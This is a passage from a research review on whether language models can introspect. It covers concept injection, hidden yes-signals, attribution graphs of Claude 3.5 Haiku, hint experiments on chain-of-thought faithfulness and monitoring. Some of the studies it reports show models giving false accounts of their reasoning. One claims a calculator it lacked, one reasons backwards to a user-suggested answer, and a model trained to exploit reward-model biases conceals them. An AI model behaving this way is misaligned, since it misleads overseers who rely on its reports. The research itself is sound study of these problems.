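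The studies also used different baselines. One is an outside model trained on examples, which may do worse because it has not learned enough from them. Another is the measured behaviour of other models, which already includes whatever the models have in common. Binder's main comparison did not include a model very similar to Llama, so it cannot show how much of Llama's advantage such a model would have shared.

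A stronger test would fine-tune two nearly identical models to behave differently, then train both to predict the behaviour of one of them. After this training, the experimenters would measure that model's behaviour again and test both models' predictions in new situations. If the model still predicted its own behaviour clearly better than the other model did, that would favour privileged access, especially if it also better predicted how often it behaved a certain way across situations. If the other model predicted equally well, Binder's result would look more like an effect of similar training.

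Developers could use the same design to test whether models know their own abilities. They could teach one twin an unusual skill using only examples of the skill, then ask both twins whether they have it before either tries to use it. An outside model that had seen the training examples would answer the same question about each twin, to check whether the answer could be inferred from the examples alone. If only the trained twin claimed the skill and the outside model could not tell which twin had it, that would be good evidence that a model can know of an ability before using it. If both twins claimed it, or if the outside model did just as well, general knowledge would remain the better explanation.

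## Experiments that change a model's internal state and ask what it notices

Comparing a model's self-descriptions with its behaviour can show that they are accurate, but not where they came from. Asking the model doesn't settle this, because models learn from text full of people describing their own thoughts, and the answer may be another confabulation.

Researchers can instead change a model's internal state and see whether its report changes too. If an experimenter inserts the concept of bread into the model's activations, she knows what a correct report would be, and nothing in the conversation mentions bread. Lindsey (2026), in *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models*, used this method, which he calls concept injection, on nine of Anthropic's Claude models.

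### How concept injection works

For the word "bread", the main version of the experiment goes like this:

1. Give the model the prompt "Tell me about bread" and record its activations at one layer, just before it starts to answer.
2. Do the same with many other words and subtract their average. The difference, *v*, represents bread as opposed to words in general.
3. In a new conversation, tell the model that a researcher can inject "thoughts" into its network and will do so on half of the trials.
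4. Ask whether it detects an injected thought and what the thought is about. While the model reads the question and answers it, add a multiple of *v* to its activations at the same layer.
5. Repeat the conversation without an injection.

If *h* stands for the activations at that layer and α for the chosen strength, the injection replaces *h* with

*h*′ = *h* + α*v*

Suppose one activation is 0.9 for the bread prompt and averages 0.1 for the other words. Its entry in *v* is then 0.8, and an injection at strength 2 raises it by 1.6. If the model reports a thought only when the experimenter adds *v*, the added numbers must have caused the report, since the text is the same in both cases.

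### Four criteria

Lindsey says that a model shows introspective awareness when its description of an internal state meets four criteria:

| Criterion | What it requires | A report that fails it |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | The description is correct | A model claims to know something it doesn't know |
| Grounding | A different state would have led to a different description | A model correctly calls itself a transformer, but only because training taught it to say so |
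| Internality | The state influences the description without passing through the model's own output | A model reads its strange earlier replies and concludes that someone has manipulated it |
| Metacognitive representation | The model internally registers that it is in the state before or while it reports it | A model under an injection of "love" starts a sentence with "I am thinking about", and "love" is simply the most probable next word |

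Concept injection can test the first three because the experimenter knows the planted concept, can remove it to see whether the report changes, and can discard any trial in which the model wrote the word before it claimed to detect a thought. Lindsey did not establish the fourth directly, which he calls an important limitation, but he offers indirect evidence. The model is asked whether anything was injected, and an urge to write "love" does not by itself produce a "yes" to that question, so some further step must turn the planted state into that answer.

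### What the Claude models reported

Claude Opus 4.1 detected and correctly named the planted concept in about 20 per cent of trials when it was injected at the best strength and in the best layer, which was about two thirds of the way through the network. None of the ordinary Claude models claimed to detect a thought in 100 trials without an injection. Opus 4.1 dates from 2025, so the 20 per cent figure is weak evidence about current models.

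Most trials failed. Weak injections usually had no effect on the answer. In one trial with "ocean", the model denied detecting anything and then remarked that the ocean remained calm. Strong injections took over the reply or turned it into garbled text.

To test whether injections simply make a model more likely to say yes, Lindsey injected the same concepts while asking unrelated questions to which the answer was no. Opus 4.1 did not say yes more often. Random patterns of numbers had to be much larger than the patterns for real concepts before the model reported anything, and even then it did so in only 9 of 100 trials.

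The result depended heavily on the prompt. When Lindsey asked only whether the model was experiencing anything unusual, without explaining injections, an injection raised the share of yes answers from 20 to 42 per cent, but only 2 of the 50 answers suggested awareness of the planted concept. The result also depended on training after the initial stage. Models trained only to predict text often falsely claimed an injection, and none of them named planted concepts more often than it raised false alarms.

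Lindsey also looked for introspection in a task that did not ask for it. He showed a Claude model a sentence, asked which word came to mind, and forced the answer to be "bread" by prefilling, which lets users write part of the model's reply. When he asked whether it had meant to say that, the model usually called the word an accident. If he had injected the concept of bread while it read the sentence, it more often said it had meant the word. Injecting unrelated concepts had less effect, and injecting bread after the forced reply had no such effect. The model was therefore comparing the word with its earlier activations, not only judging whether the word suited the conversation.

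Once it had accepted the word, the model made up a reason for having thought of bread. So a single reply can be partly confabulated and partly dependent on the model's internal state. The most effective layer in this experiment was only slightly past the middle of the network, which suggests that models have several narrow mechanisms of this kind and no general access to their own processing.

### Control over internal states

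A model might also be able to change its internal state on request. Lindsey told models to copy a sentence while thinking about aquariums, or while not thinking about them, and measured how closely their activations matched the pattern for aquariums. In every model, the match was closer when the model was told to think about aquariums, and promising a reward for thinking about them had about the same effect. Lindsey acknowledges that this control may not require introspective awareness. The word "aquariums" is in the prompt, and the instruction may lead later layers to attend more to it.

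Aoki and colleagues removed this clue. They borrowed a technique called neurofeedback, in which people see a score computed from their brain activity and learn to raise it without knowing what it measures. In their version, a language model had to write the same sentence 50 times and received a score from 0 to 100 after each one. A probe computed the score from the model's activations, for example by measuring how positive the sentence appeared in them. Nothing in the conversation revealed what the score measured, so the model could raise it reliably only by using information about its own activations.

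The researchers rewarded positive activations in some sessions and negative ones in others, then compared the two. They ran 120 comparisons across four open models, three kinds of content and five layers, measuring both the activations and how the model judged the sentence. The difference was statistically significant and in the expected direction in 45 comparisons, but it was always small, and the significant results came largely from one model and one kind of content.

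Ji-An and colleagues had reported much clearer control over activations in 2025. Their models saw sentences labelled by a probe and then had to write one that fitted a label. Aoki and colleagues object that a model could do this by seeing kind examples and writing an obviously kind sentence, as any reader of the conversation could. Failure at the stricter task removes the best reason to think that models have this control, though it doesn't prove that they lack it.

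### Detecting a thought without knowing what it is

Lindsey counted a trial as a success only if the model both reported an injection and named the concept. Lederman and Mahowald (2026), in *Emergent Introspection in AI is Content-Agnostic*, measured the two separately in two of the largest open models, using 821 concepts. The rates varied with the layer that received the injection, and they cover only coherent replies:

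| | Qwen3-235B | Llama 3.1 405B |
|---|---|---|
| Reported an injected thought | 3.6% to 53.9% | 4.3% to 31.7% |
| Named the right concept | 1.3% to 13.9% | 0.7% to 12.9% |
| False reports without an injection | 0 of 30 | 0 of 50 |

A model that makes no false reports in thirty trials could still have a false-report rate of nearly 10 per cent, but Qwen's detection rate at the best layer was far higher than that.

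The wrong guesses suggest that the models can detect an injection without even partial access to the planted concept. With partial access, one would expect near misses, such as "cake" for "bread", but the guesses tended to be common words for pleasant, concrete things, whatever the researchers had injected. Qwen named a specific wrong concept 4,733 times, and 74.8 per cent of those guesses were "apple". Llama's most common wrong guess was also "apple", at 21.3 per cent. "Apple" seems to be Qwen's default example of a word, since Qwen gives it a probability of 97 per cent when asked to "Name a word" with no injection.

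Lederman and Mahowald conclude that the models detect that something is unusual but not what it is. On their account, a model can still name the injected concept correctly because injecting a concept such as bread makes the model more likely to write about bread, so the right word may appear if it writes for long enough.

They tested this account in three ways. First, they stopped the injection before Qwen began to answer. It detected injections almost as often as before, but for injections at later layers it mentioned the planted concept much less. Second, they measured how far into the reply each guess appeared. Wrong guesses came after about 12 words on average, and correct ones after about 15 to 43, depending on the layer. Third, they set the model's earlier reply to the planted word, as if it had said "Bread" for no reason. This raised correct naming by up to 17.7 percentage points in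 Qwen and detection by up to 11.4, and it produced no false reports when there was no injection. They note that Nisbett and Wilson similarly described people as making up plausible accounts of processes they could not observe.

### False claims under injection

Lederman and Mahowald also found that injections make models answer yes to questions that merely resemble the one about their own state. They told Qwen that a different model might have received an injection and asked whether that model had. For injections at many layers, Qwen answered yes to this question as often as to the one about itself, so its reports of injected thoughts at those layers are poor evidence of introspection.

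At other layers the model said yes much more often about itself, but it still made false claims. At one such layer and strength, it said in 29 per cent of coherent replies that it felt as if it had hands, and in 16.3 per cent it agreed that Donald Trump was injecting thoughts into a cow. It reported its own injections more often than it made any of these false claims at the same layers, so the authors conclude that some detection is real. The detection rates in the table may still partly reflect a general readiness to agree with strange claims, which a control that asks only ordinary factual questions would miss.

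### A signal missing from the answer

A model can also make the opposite mistake and answer "no" when asked about an injection that its activations clearly register. In *Latent Introspection*, Pearson-Vogel, Vanek and colleagues (2026) studied this in an open Qwen model with 32 billion weights and 64 layers. They injected a concept only during the first exchange of a conversation and removed it before asking about the injection. The model could detect it only from traces in the values stored for earlier tokens. They recorded the exact probability of "yes" instead of sampling answers.

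When the question was plain, this probability was 0.2 per cent without an injection and 0.3 per cent with one. A tester who read only the answers would have concluded that the model could not detect injections. The researchers then used the logit lens, a method that converts an intermediate layer's activations into token probabilities by applying the network's last step to them. With an injection, the probability of "yes" rose strongly towards layer 60 and dropped in the last two or three layers. Lederman and Mahowald saw the same pattern in both of their models, in trials where the model said it detected nothing.

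The model was much more likely to report an injection when the prompt gave it relevant information. Pearson-Vogel and colleagues added a text that explained how a transformer can use its earlier internal states and included the summary of Lindsey's paper. The probability of "yes" rose to 39.9 per cent with an injection but only to 0.8 per cent without one. Filler text of the same length had little effect on this question.

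But an accurate explanation was not generally the best prompt. Accuracy here is the average of the share of injections the model detected and the share of trials without an injection in which it correctly said no. With the explanatory text, accuracy was (39.9 + 99.2) / 2, or about 70 per cent. With a vague question about whether any concept seemed particularly salient, it was 68 per cent with no added text and 84 per cent with the meaningless filler. In a 70-billion-weight Llama model, the explanatory text lowered accuracy from 75.2 to 37.9 per cent, so a prompt that works for one model may fail for another.

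An injection also changed some answers unrelated to introspection. Answers to simple factual questions hardly changed, but on questions that many people get wrong, such as whether snakes have eyelids, the probability of "yes" rose by as much as 25.8 percentage points. Under several prompts, the probability changed more on these questions than on the question about injected thoughts.

The 32-billion-weight model could also pick the planted concept from a shuffled list of nine, if the researchers read its choice from a late intermediate layer. Under the best prompt, it chose "programming" 99.9 per cent of the time when that was the planted concept, but it never identified "cats" or "bread". This result seems to contradict the view that models detect injections without knowing their content. Lederman and Mahowald reply that the result shows only that traces of the concept remained, not that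 the model recognized them as an injected thought. Pearson-Vogel and colleagues accept this limit on their evidence.

One possible reason for the lost signal is that models deny injections by default. *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness* (2026) describes "gate" features that push a model towards denying an injection, and "evidence carrier" features, active earlier in the network, that suppress the gates when a planted concept is present. According to Pearson-Vogel and colleagues, the same work found that removing the directions in a model's activations that produce refusals raised detection from 10.8 to 63.8 per cent, while false reports rose from 0 to 7.3 per cent. It also found that models that had only had the initial training on text lacked the ability altogether. Later training may therefore give a model this ability and also teach it to deny having it.

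Nobody trained these models to detect injections, and without the right prompt the 32-billion-weight Qwen model would have denied that it could detect them. Pearson-Vogel and colleagues suggest that other abilities could be hidden in the same way, but they don't claim that this is likely or common.

### Whether detecting an anomaly is introspection

According to Pearson-Vogel and colleagues' summary, Singh, Linzen and Ravfogel found that models that report injections cannot reliably distinguish a change to their activations from a matching change to the text they read. On this view, the models can detect odd input in general but have no particular access to their own states. *A mechanistic study of language model introspection* (2026) replies that detecting an anomaly can itself be introspection. A model's report of an anomaly meets Lindsey's criteria if the researcher caused the anomaly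 inside the network and the report depends on it without simply translating it into words.

They disagree partly about how much the word "introspection" should cover. In practice, a model's self-report is hard to rely on when many things could have caused it, because the report gives little evidence of which one did. *Did I See It or Think It?* (2026) extends the method to models that also process images, and varies the picture independently of the planted concept to separate their effects.

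A model may fail to report an internal state even when the information is available to it. *All Quiet on the Neural Front* (2026) injected an activation pattern that represents pain. The pattern changed the model's behaviour, and researchers could still read it from the activations where the model formed its answer. But the untrained model reported the state no more often than in matched control trials, with one exception where it did so 2.2 percentage points more often. After training, the same model could name the state without error.

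### Training models to sense their own processing

In *A Sense of Proprioception in Language Models*, Geiping (2026) trained models to answer questions about their own activations, with feedback on the correct answers. He borrows the term proprioception from the human sense of where one's limbs are and distinguishes it from introspection because an observer can check every answer.

His main example uses networks that choose among many blocks, called experts, for each token. He asked, for example, which expert ranked highest in layer 17 for the word "cat". In a layer with 256 experts, a random guess has a 1 in 256 chance of being right. The text of the conversation doesn't contain the answer, but anyone who can record the network's activity can look it up.

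Training can change the correct answers, so Geiping took each answer from the same forward pass he used to train the model. A model could also do well by memorizing which expert usually handles the word "cat", so he gave less weight to examples that a simple lookup table would have got right.

The models learned to answer most of these questions, including how uncertain they had been about the next token and which token an intermediate layer favoured. They did not learn to report the leading expert's share of the routing weight. When training had changed the correct answer, they mostly gave the new one, which suggests that they were reading their current state. But when tiny rounding differences decided between two experts, the models usually named one of the two without being able to identify which one the network had used.

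These results show that a transformer can learn to report some of its internal processing accurately with the right feedback. They don't show that the skill extends to questions about ability, and Geiping found little change in the models' honesty or truthfulness. *Did I See It or Think It?* warns that trained reports may rely on signals that merely correlate with the state being reported.

### Acting on a preference before being able to describe it

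Atkinson, Plunkett and Bau (2026), in *Identifying Introspection From the Inside*, studied states that training had produced, which resemble abilities more closely than planted concepts do. They trained Qwen models to make choices for 100 fictional characters. One character, Gregor Samsa, chooses between washing machines that differ in features such as noise and price. The researchers gave each character random weights for five features and trained the models only on the resulting choices. In separate conversations, they asked the models how heavily each feature counted. Because the weights were random, the models could not infer them from common sense.

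The largest model, with 32 billion weights, learned to choose well before it could describe its choices:

| Correlation | Earlier version | Later version |
|---|---|---|
| Intended weights and weights inferred from choices | 0.82 | 0.92 |
| Weights inferred from choices and reported weights | 0.25 | 0.83 |

The researchers never trained the model to report the weights. None of the smaller models learned to describe their new preferences accurately when training could change all their layers. The 14-billion-parameter model did much better when training could change only the first 10, 15 or 20 of its 40 layers. In the 32-billion-parameter model, too, the information about preferences had moved 5 or 6 layers earlier by the time its reports became accurate. Atkinson and colleagues suggest that a model can describe a preference only if the preference is stored early enough for the parts of the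 network that produce descriptions to use it.

The researchers tested whether the same parts of the network produced both the choices and the reports, because accurate reports alone would not show introspection. They made 32 pairs of models, with one model in each pair reporting its preferences accurately and the other not. They then estimated how much each part of the newly trained weights contributed to choosing and to reporting. The average similarity between the two patterns of contributions was 0.34 in the accurate models and 0.08 in the others, where 1 means the patterns are the same.

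This test doesn't require anyone to read the report, which would be useful when nobody can check what a model says about itself. But the two groups' scores overlapped, so a low score doesn't show that a particular model's report is ungrounded. The preferences were also much simpler than most things users would want to ask about. The order of events may also depend on the conditions. The 32-billion-weight model's reports were fairly accurate throughout training in a single run where it could reason before answering, and a Gemma model of similar size showed no such delay.

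### From a planted state to an ability

A model may be able to detect a planted concept without knowing what it can do. The experimenter adds the concept to the model's activations at a particular moment, at a strength chosen to make it stand out, but an ability to repair bugs may not be represented in any single forward pass. Detecting anomalies would not reveal that ability either, because the processing behind a well-learned skill is normal for that model.

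Sensing its current state could still help a model predict whether it will succeed at the task at hand, but the signal may be wrong. Lindsey describes earlier work in which the mechanism that judged whether a model knew about a person or thing appeared to operate separately from the mechanisms that retrieved the facts. Such a model can report that it knows something and then fail to produce it.

Atkinson's experiment comes closest to testing whether a model knows its own abilities, although it concerned preferences rather than success at a task. If a developer had questioned the earlier version of the 32-billion-weight model without letting it reason, the model would have poorly described choices it was already making well.

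## Comparisons of models' explanations with their measured mechanisms

A model can also do arithmetic correctly and then misdescribe its method. In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues at Anthropic (2025) traced part of the computation that Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small model released in October 2024, uses to add 36 and 59. The model's explanation of its method did not match what they traced.

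### How a model adds 36 and 59

Children learn to add the last digits first (6 + 9 = 15), write down the 5, carry the 1 and then add the tens. Haiku did something else. Two paths ran side by side within a single forward pass:

| Path | What its features respond to, in order | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Rough size | adding a number near 57; adding a number near 36 to one near 60 | the sum is near 92 |
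| Last digit | adding a number that ends in 9; adding one that ends in 6 to one that ends in 9 | the sum ends in 5 |

Neither path is enough alone, because the first gives only an approximate size and the second fits 85 and 105 as well as 95. Together they give the model's answer, 95, which is the only number ending in 5 that is close to 92.

When the researchers asked how it had reached the answer, the model replied that it had added the ones, "carried the 1" and then added the tens. They also traced the answer in this conversation and found that the model used the same features, so it had not switched to the school method when a person asked the question. Its explanation was partly right, since one path does combine the 6 and the 9, but the traced paths contain no carrying.

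Lindsey and colleagues suggest that the model learned to add and learned to explain addition in two separate ways. It learned to explain by imitating explanations in its training text, most of which describe the method taught in school. It learned to add because training adjusted its weights until its answers were right, and nothing in that process required its explanation to match the method it uses.

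The feature for adding 6 and 9 was also active in text that didn't ask for a sum. In a citation of volume 36 of the journal *Polymer*, it helped the model predict the year of publication, 1995, apparently by adding 36 to 1959, the year before the first volume. When the researchers replaced it with the feature for adding 9 and 9, the predicted year changed to 1998. To list all the tasks it uses addition for, the model would have to include dating journal articles, which most people would not think to mention.

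### How the researchers traced the paths

The researchers first built a replacement model by training 30 million features to stand in for Haiku's MLP layers, with only a few active at a time. They interpreted each feature from the inputs that activated it. For arithmetic, they plotted each feature's activity on all 10,000 sums from 0 + 0 to 99 + 99. They then calculated how strongly each active feature influenced the others and the answer, and removed the minor ones. The result is an attribution graph, a diagram of the main steps from prompt to answer. *Circuit Tracing*, the companion paper, describes the method in full.

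An attribution graph is only a hypothesis about the original model, so the researchers tested their graphs by changing features in Haiku itself. For example, when Haiku was asked for the capital of the state containing Dallas, the graph of its answer included a step for Texas. When the researchers suppressed the Texas features and activated those for California, Haiku answered "Sacramento" instead of "Austin".

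The method gave satisfying insight into only about a quarter of the prompts tried, and the published cases are successes that capture a small part of what the model does. The replacement model leaves some of the original activity unexplained. It copies Haiku's attention patterns without explaining them, so a graph can't show why the model attended to one part of the prompt rather than another. The unexplained part could in principle include a carrying step. The case against Haiku's explanation is still good, because the two paths together account for the answer without a carrying step.

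### Tracing written reasoning

Many models write a chain of thought, intermediate text that leads up to an answer. Lindsey and colleagues traced one chain of thought that matched the computation and two that did not. In the first, Haiku had to find the square root of 0.64, and the graph showed it working from the square root of 64, as it had written.

In the other two problems, Haiku needed the cosine of 23,423, which it can't calculate directly. In one, it claimed to have used a calculator, although it had none and the graph showed no sign of a calculation. In the other, the user had suggested that the final answer was 4. Haiku had to multiply the cosine by 5 to get that answer, so it worked backwards from 4 and reported a cosine of 0.8. When the researchers changed the suggested answer, Haiku changed its written reasoning to reach the new one. In the square root problem, Haiku kept to the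 correct value whatever the user suggested.

Tracing can also support a model's explanation. The researchers described a pregnant patient with high blood pressure and abdominal pain, and asked Haiku which other symptom to check for. It chose visual disturbances and explained that the case suggested pre-eclampsia, a serious complication of pregnancy. Features for pre-eclampsia were active before it answered, though the word was not in the prompt. When the researchers suppressed these features, Haiku's most likely reply changed to loss of appetite, a symptom of another disease it had considered. So its explanation named a real cause of its answer. The explanation may still have come from medical knowledge rather than access to those features, since a doctor reading the conversation would have said the same.

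A model may give a false explanation even when it has the correct information. The team also studied a model that other researchers had trained to exploit known biases in the system that scored its answers, and to keep this secret. A feature representing those biases was active in all 100 test conversations. The model often added an unrequested verse after a poem because it had learned that the scoring system favoured such verses. Suppressing the bias features cut the probability of this from about 48 to 12 per cent. Asking the model about its motives would have revealed nothing, because training had penalized it for mentioning them.

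### Planted hints

Attribution graphs take a lot of work and require access to the weights. Researchers can test many more explanations by adding a hint to a prompt. Suppose a model answers B to a multiple-choice question, but switches to C when the experimenter asks again and adds that a professor favours C. If its chain of thought gives scientific reasons for C and never mentions the professor, it has left out something that probably changed the answer.

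Turpin and colleagues introduced this test in 2023. In some of their prompts, the correct answers to the example questions appeared in a patterned position, and models followed the pattern without mentioning it, just as Nisbett and Wilson's shoppers never mentioned the position of the stockings. In 2025 Chen and colleagues at Anthropic tested two reasoning models with six kinds of hint. When a hint changed the model's answer, Claude 3.7 Sonnet acknowledged the hint only 25 per cent of the time, and DeepSeek-R1 39 per cent. Models trained by reinforcement learning to exploit hints for reward mentioned doing so less than 2 per cent of the time.

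In *Lie to Me*, Young (2026) repeated the test on 12 open models. Each model answered 498 questions without a hint and with each of the same six kinds of hint, for 41,832 runs in all. The models acknowledged between 39.7 and 89.9 per cent of the hints that changed their answers. Training type predicted these rates better than model size did. Acknowledgement also varied by kind of hint, falling to 53.9 per cent for hints that invite flattery of the user and 35.5 per cent for those that appeal to consistency. Young also cites a study by Cornish and Rogers in which DeepSeek-R1 acknowledged 94.6 per cent of harmful hints but fewer than 2 per cent of helpful ones.

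Part of the spread comes from how researchers decide what counts as an acknowledgement. Young had earlier applied three classification methods to the same 10,276 cases, and the acknowledgement rates differed by up to 12.9 percentage points. For hints that invite flattery, agreement between methods was as low as 0.06 on a scale where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect agreement.

The newest replication, *CoTs remain monitorable when being unfaithful requires computation* (2026), used more complex hints, which a model has to decode before it can follow them. Only some of the eleven models tested could decode such a hint without writing anything down, and even they rarely followed one without mentioning it. Nobody had told the models to hide anything, and the paper conjectures that later training makes writing the steps out a habit. This is consistent with the low rates at which models mention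 simpler hints, such as a professor's opinion, because a model doesn't have to decode those and so has less reason to write about them.

### What an omission proves

A model's failure to mention a hint is weaker evidence of poor self-knowledge than Haiku's claim to have carried the 1. The researchers asked Haiku directly how it had done the addition, and they could compare its specific answer with a trace. In a hint experiment, nobody asks the model what influenced it. The model writes a chain of thought to solve a problem, and the text can leave out one cause while describing others correctly. The answer may also have changed for a reason other than the hint, in which case the hint had no influence to report.

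A model can also take in a hint and not mention it in its answer. *Why Models Know But Don't Say* (2026) sorted 10,506 answers that hints had influenced by whether keywords referring to the hint appeared in the model's private reasoning, in its visible answer, or in both:

| | Answer mentions the hint | Answer omits it |
|---|---|---|
| Reasoning mentions the hint | 32.4% | 55.4% |
| Reasoning omits it | 0.5% | 11.8% |

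A user who read only the answers would have missed the hint in about two thirds of cases, though the model had mentioned it in its reasoning in most of those cases. The information can also be present before the model writes anything. *Knowledge Knows, Verbalization Tells* (2026) describes work by Mirtaheri and Belkin in which probes applied before the first word of reasoning predicted whether the model would use a hint as well as a language model did after reading the entire chain of thought.

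Mentioning a hint isn't strong evidence of introspection either. Any reader can see the hint in the prompt, and a keyword search for mentions of the professor also counts sentences that deny his opinion mattered.

An omission is a problem for anyone who monitors a model by reading its reasoning, whatever the cause. How serious it is depends on the set-up. *Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness of Reasoning Models* (2026) reports that a monitor detected 60 to 94 per cent of changes in behaviour when the prompt stated the cue explicitly. Baker and colleagues, whom Young cites, argue that a chain of thought can be useful for monitoring even if it doesn't fully match the computation.

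### Explanations that help an observer predict

Hint experiments test for failures in models' explanations, while *A Positive Case for Faithfulness* (Mayne, Kang and colleagues, 2026) tests whether an explanation helps an observer predict what the model will do next. Suppose a model judges that a patient has heart disease and explains that his age was decisive. If the explanation is good, it should help someone predict the model's judgement of a similar but younger patient.

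They tested 18 models, including members of the GPT-5, Claude 4.5 and Gemini 3 families, on 7,000 pairs of similar cases from data on health, income, employment and moral dilemmas. In most of the data, the two cases in a pair differed in at most two features. Five models, some of them also among the 18, acted as observers. They saw the tested model's first answer and predicted its second, once without the explanation and once with it. If *A* is the observers' accuracy without the explanation and *B* their accuracy with it, the score is

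(*B* − *A*) / (1 − *A*)

If explanations raise observers' accuracy from 75 to 82.5 per cent, they remove 7.5 of the 25 percentage points of error, so the score is 30 per cent. The 18 models scored between 11.0 and 36.5 per cent, so every model's explanations helped. They raised raw accuracy by 3.8 to 10.8 percentage points.

The explanations also helped more than ones written by other models that had given the same answer, even when those models were stronger. Mayne and colleagues take this as a sign of privileged access. Blandfort and Pawar found no such advantage, but they asked for rates across many situations, whereas each explanation in Mayne's study concerned one case that the model was judging at the time. As in Binder's experiment, the advantage could also come from something any similar model would share.

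For 5 to 15 per cent of the pairs, depending on the model, an explanation led all five observers to the wrong prediction. In one moral dilemma, GPT-5.2 had to choose between letting a car kill four men and swerving into four women. It let the car continue and cited a principle of not taking active measures. With the sexes reversed, it swerved into the men. In the income data, however, misleading explanations were most closely associated with education and occupation, and hardly at all with sex or race, which is evidence against the view that models are hiding social biases. Mayne and colleagues conclude that models mostly have trouble putting into words how they use the features that matter most to the task.

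An explanation can pass this test without describing the actual mechanism. For example, an observer who believed that Haiku carries the 1 would correctly predict its answer to 37 + 59. The results show that explanations contain information about which facts affect a model's decisions and how much, but they don't show how the network combines those facts.

### Training a model to explain its own features

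Li, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *Training Language Models to Explain Their Own Computations*, trained models to describe the mechanism itself, using interpretability methods to supply the correct answers. The model to be explained, or target, was Llama 3.1 8B. They taught explainer models to answer three kinds of question about it:

- What kind of text activates a given feature? If a direction responds to Tokyo, NYC and Paris, the answer might be "city names".
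- How would the output change if activations from another prompt, such as one about Rome, replaced those for a prompt about Paris?
- Would the answer change if someone removed part of the prompt, such as a hint?

For the first kind, they inserted the feature's direction into the explainer as if it were a word and trained the explainer to produce the description. They then tested it on features it had not seen. The first column of scores below shows how well the new descriptions matched existing ones, according to a language model acting as judge. The second shows how well they predicted activity along whole activation patterns, which the explainers had not trained on. Both run up to 100:

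| Explainer | New features | Whole activations |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B (the target itself) | 76.2 | 49.7 |
| Llama 3 8B | 77.0 | 49.3 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, trained to follow instructions | 77.1 | 46.9 |
| Qwen3 8B | 70.3 | 21.1 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 63.9 | 12.6 |
| Llama 3.1 70B, activations aligned first | 74.1 | 33.8 |
| Copying the description of the most similar known feature | 58.5 | 38.9 |
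| Llama 3.1 8B without this training | 40.1 | 43.3 |

With only 0.8 per cent of the training data, the target model explained its own features as well as the copying method did, so it was not just memorizing descriptions and reusing the nearest one.

The much larger 70B model did worse because a direction has meaning only for a network that uses it in the same way. Llama 3.1 8B's weights already process activations in its own format, such as a list of activations for city names. A model with activations of a different size has to learn a translation. When Li and colleagues began by training that translation to match the two models' activations, the 70B model's score rose from 63.9 to 74.1 with no change in its general ability.

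The result is limited as evidence of self-knowledge. In the same table, Llama 3 8B, an earlier version of the target, explained the target's features as well as the target did. By the near-twin standard that Song, Mahowald and Hu applied, the advantage comes from being similar to the target rather than from being the target. Li and colleagues also trained the explainer while keeping the target fixed, which they acknowledge is not self-explanation in the strictest sense. The explainer also received each direction as an input, whereas a model that introspects would have to find it in its own processing. These limits matter little to a developer who wants descriptions of a model's features, because a retrained copy or a closely related model could provide them.

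### What a model is ready to put into words

If training can make some internal states reportable, it is useful to know which ones already are. In *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, Gurnee and colleagues (2026) looked for activations that make a model more likely to say a particular word, immediately or later.

Their tool, the Jacobian lens, measures how a small change to the activations *h* at one layer affects the final layer, at the same token and at later ones. They averaged this effect over 1,000 prompts to get a table of numbers, *J*, for each layer. Leaving out some rescaling, the lens then scores every word in the vocabulary:

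scores = *W* *J* *h*

*W* is the network's own last step, which turns final activations into word scores. The logit lens, which revealed the suppressed "yes" in the Qwen model, leaves out *J* and so assumes that all layers use the same format. Averaging over many prompts separates what an activation generally inclines the model to say from its effect in one context.

When Claude Sonnet 4.5 counted to five, the lens showed "halfway" and "done", words that appeared in neither the prompt nor the reply. When the model read buggy code, the lens showed signs that the model had noticed the bug. Only a few such word directions are strongly active at once. The researchers call the combinations they form the J-space and compare it to the global workspace, a neuroscience theory that people can report only the few contents the brain broadcasts widely. They take no position on whether models have experiences.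 In their commentary *Does Claude possess a conscious global workspace?*, the neuroscientists Dehaene and Naccache (2026) mention that the Anthropic report changed partly in response to their questions.

Most of a model's processing happens outside the J-space. When the J-space was suppressed, a model could still speak fluently and parse its input, but it struggled with complex internal reasoning. According to Anthropic's summary, recalling simple facts and using correct grammar don't involve the J-space either. If this is right, a model may be least able to describe the skills it performs most automatically, like the man who couldn't say how he had come up with his mother's maiden name. Haiku's addition paths look like this kind of processing, but this is a guess because they were found in a different model with a different method.

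The boundary need not be permanent. Geiping's models learned to report which expert had handled a word, and that selection is among the most automatic processing in a model. The lens is also approximate, because it finds only concepts that correspond to a single token and its readings are mostly noise in the first third of the network. A model may therefore still be able to report a state that the lens misses.

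The J-space may also connect a model's reports with its behaviour. Gurnee and colleagues trained a model to state ethical principles if someone interrupted it and asked it to reflect. Its behaviour improved even when nobody interrupted, and suppressing the newly trained representations largely undid the improvement. Such reports and the behaviour they describe therefore seem to share some representations.

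### Which explanations a developer can check

Suppose a coding assistant says it found a fault because of the line number in the error message. A developer can check this without examining the model's internals, by deleting the line number and running the assistant again several times. If the assistant still finds the fault just as often, the line number wasn't necessary. The same method can test any claim about a removable part of the input, such as a hint.

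Checking a claim about an internal step, such as having compared the types of two variables, requires access to the weights. Researchers can sometimes confirm or refute such a claim if the step leads to a single token, as in the addition and pre-eclampsia cases, but a whole repair is still too long to trace reliably. They also can't use current graphs to test an explanation of why the assistant looked at one file and not another, because the graphs don't trace how attention patterns form. *Verbalising Model's Computation for Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness Detection* (2026) takes a less detailed approach, using J-space readings to look for general differences between faithful and unfaithful reasoning over the course of a text.

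A claim that nothing else influenced an answer is harder to check, since no trace covers the whole computation. When the assistant says it can repair faults of this type, there is no single mechanism to compare the claim with. Even a complete trace of one successful repair would explain only that repair, so the developer would still have to test the assistant on other faults.

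## Tests that draw out abilities earlier tests missed

A model may do much better with an untried prompt, but neither the developer nor the model has evidence of this until someone tries it. In 2022, researchers found one such large gain by adding one sentence to the prompt.

### Five words before the answer

*Large Language Models are Zero-Shot Reasoners* (Kojima, Gu and colleagues, 2022) reports tests of text-davinci-002, an OpenAI model already available to the public, on MultiArith, a set of multi-step arithmetic word problems. The model got 17.7 per cent of the problems right when asked for the answer directly, and 78.7 per cent when the researchers began its reply with "Let's think step by step".

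The researchers used two prompts. In response to the first, the model continued the sentence by writing out its reasoning. The researchers then gave this text back to the model, added "Therefore, the answer (arabic numerals) is", and took the first number it wrote as its answer. The model always chose its most probable token, so the gain did not come from random sampling.

Other prompts gave other scores on the same problems:

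| Prompt | Correct answers |
|---|---|
| Question only | 17.7% |
| Eight solved examples without reasoning | 33.8% |
| "Let's think" | 57.5% |
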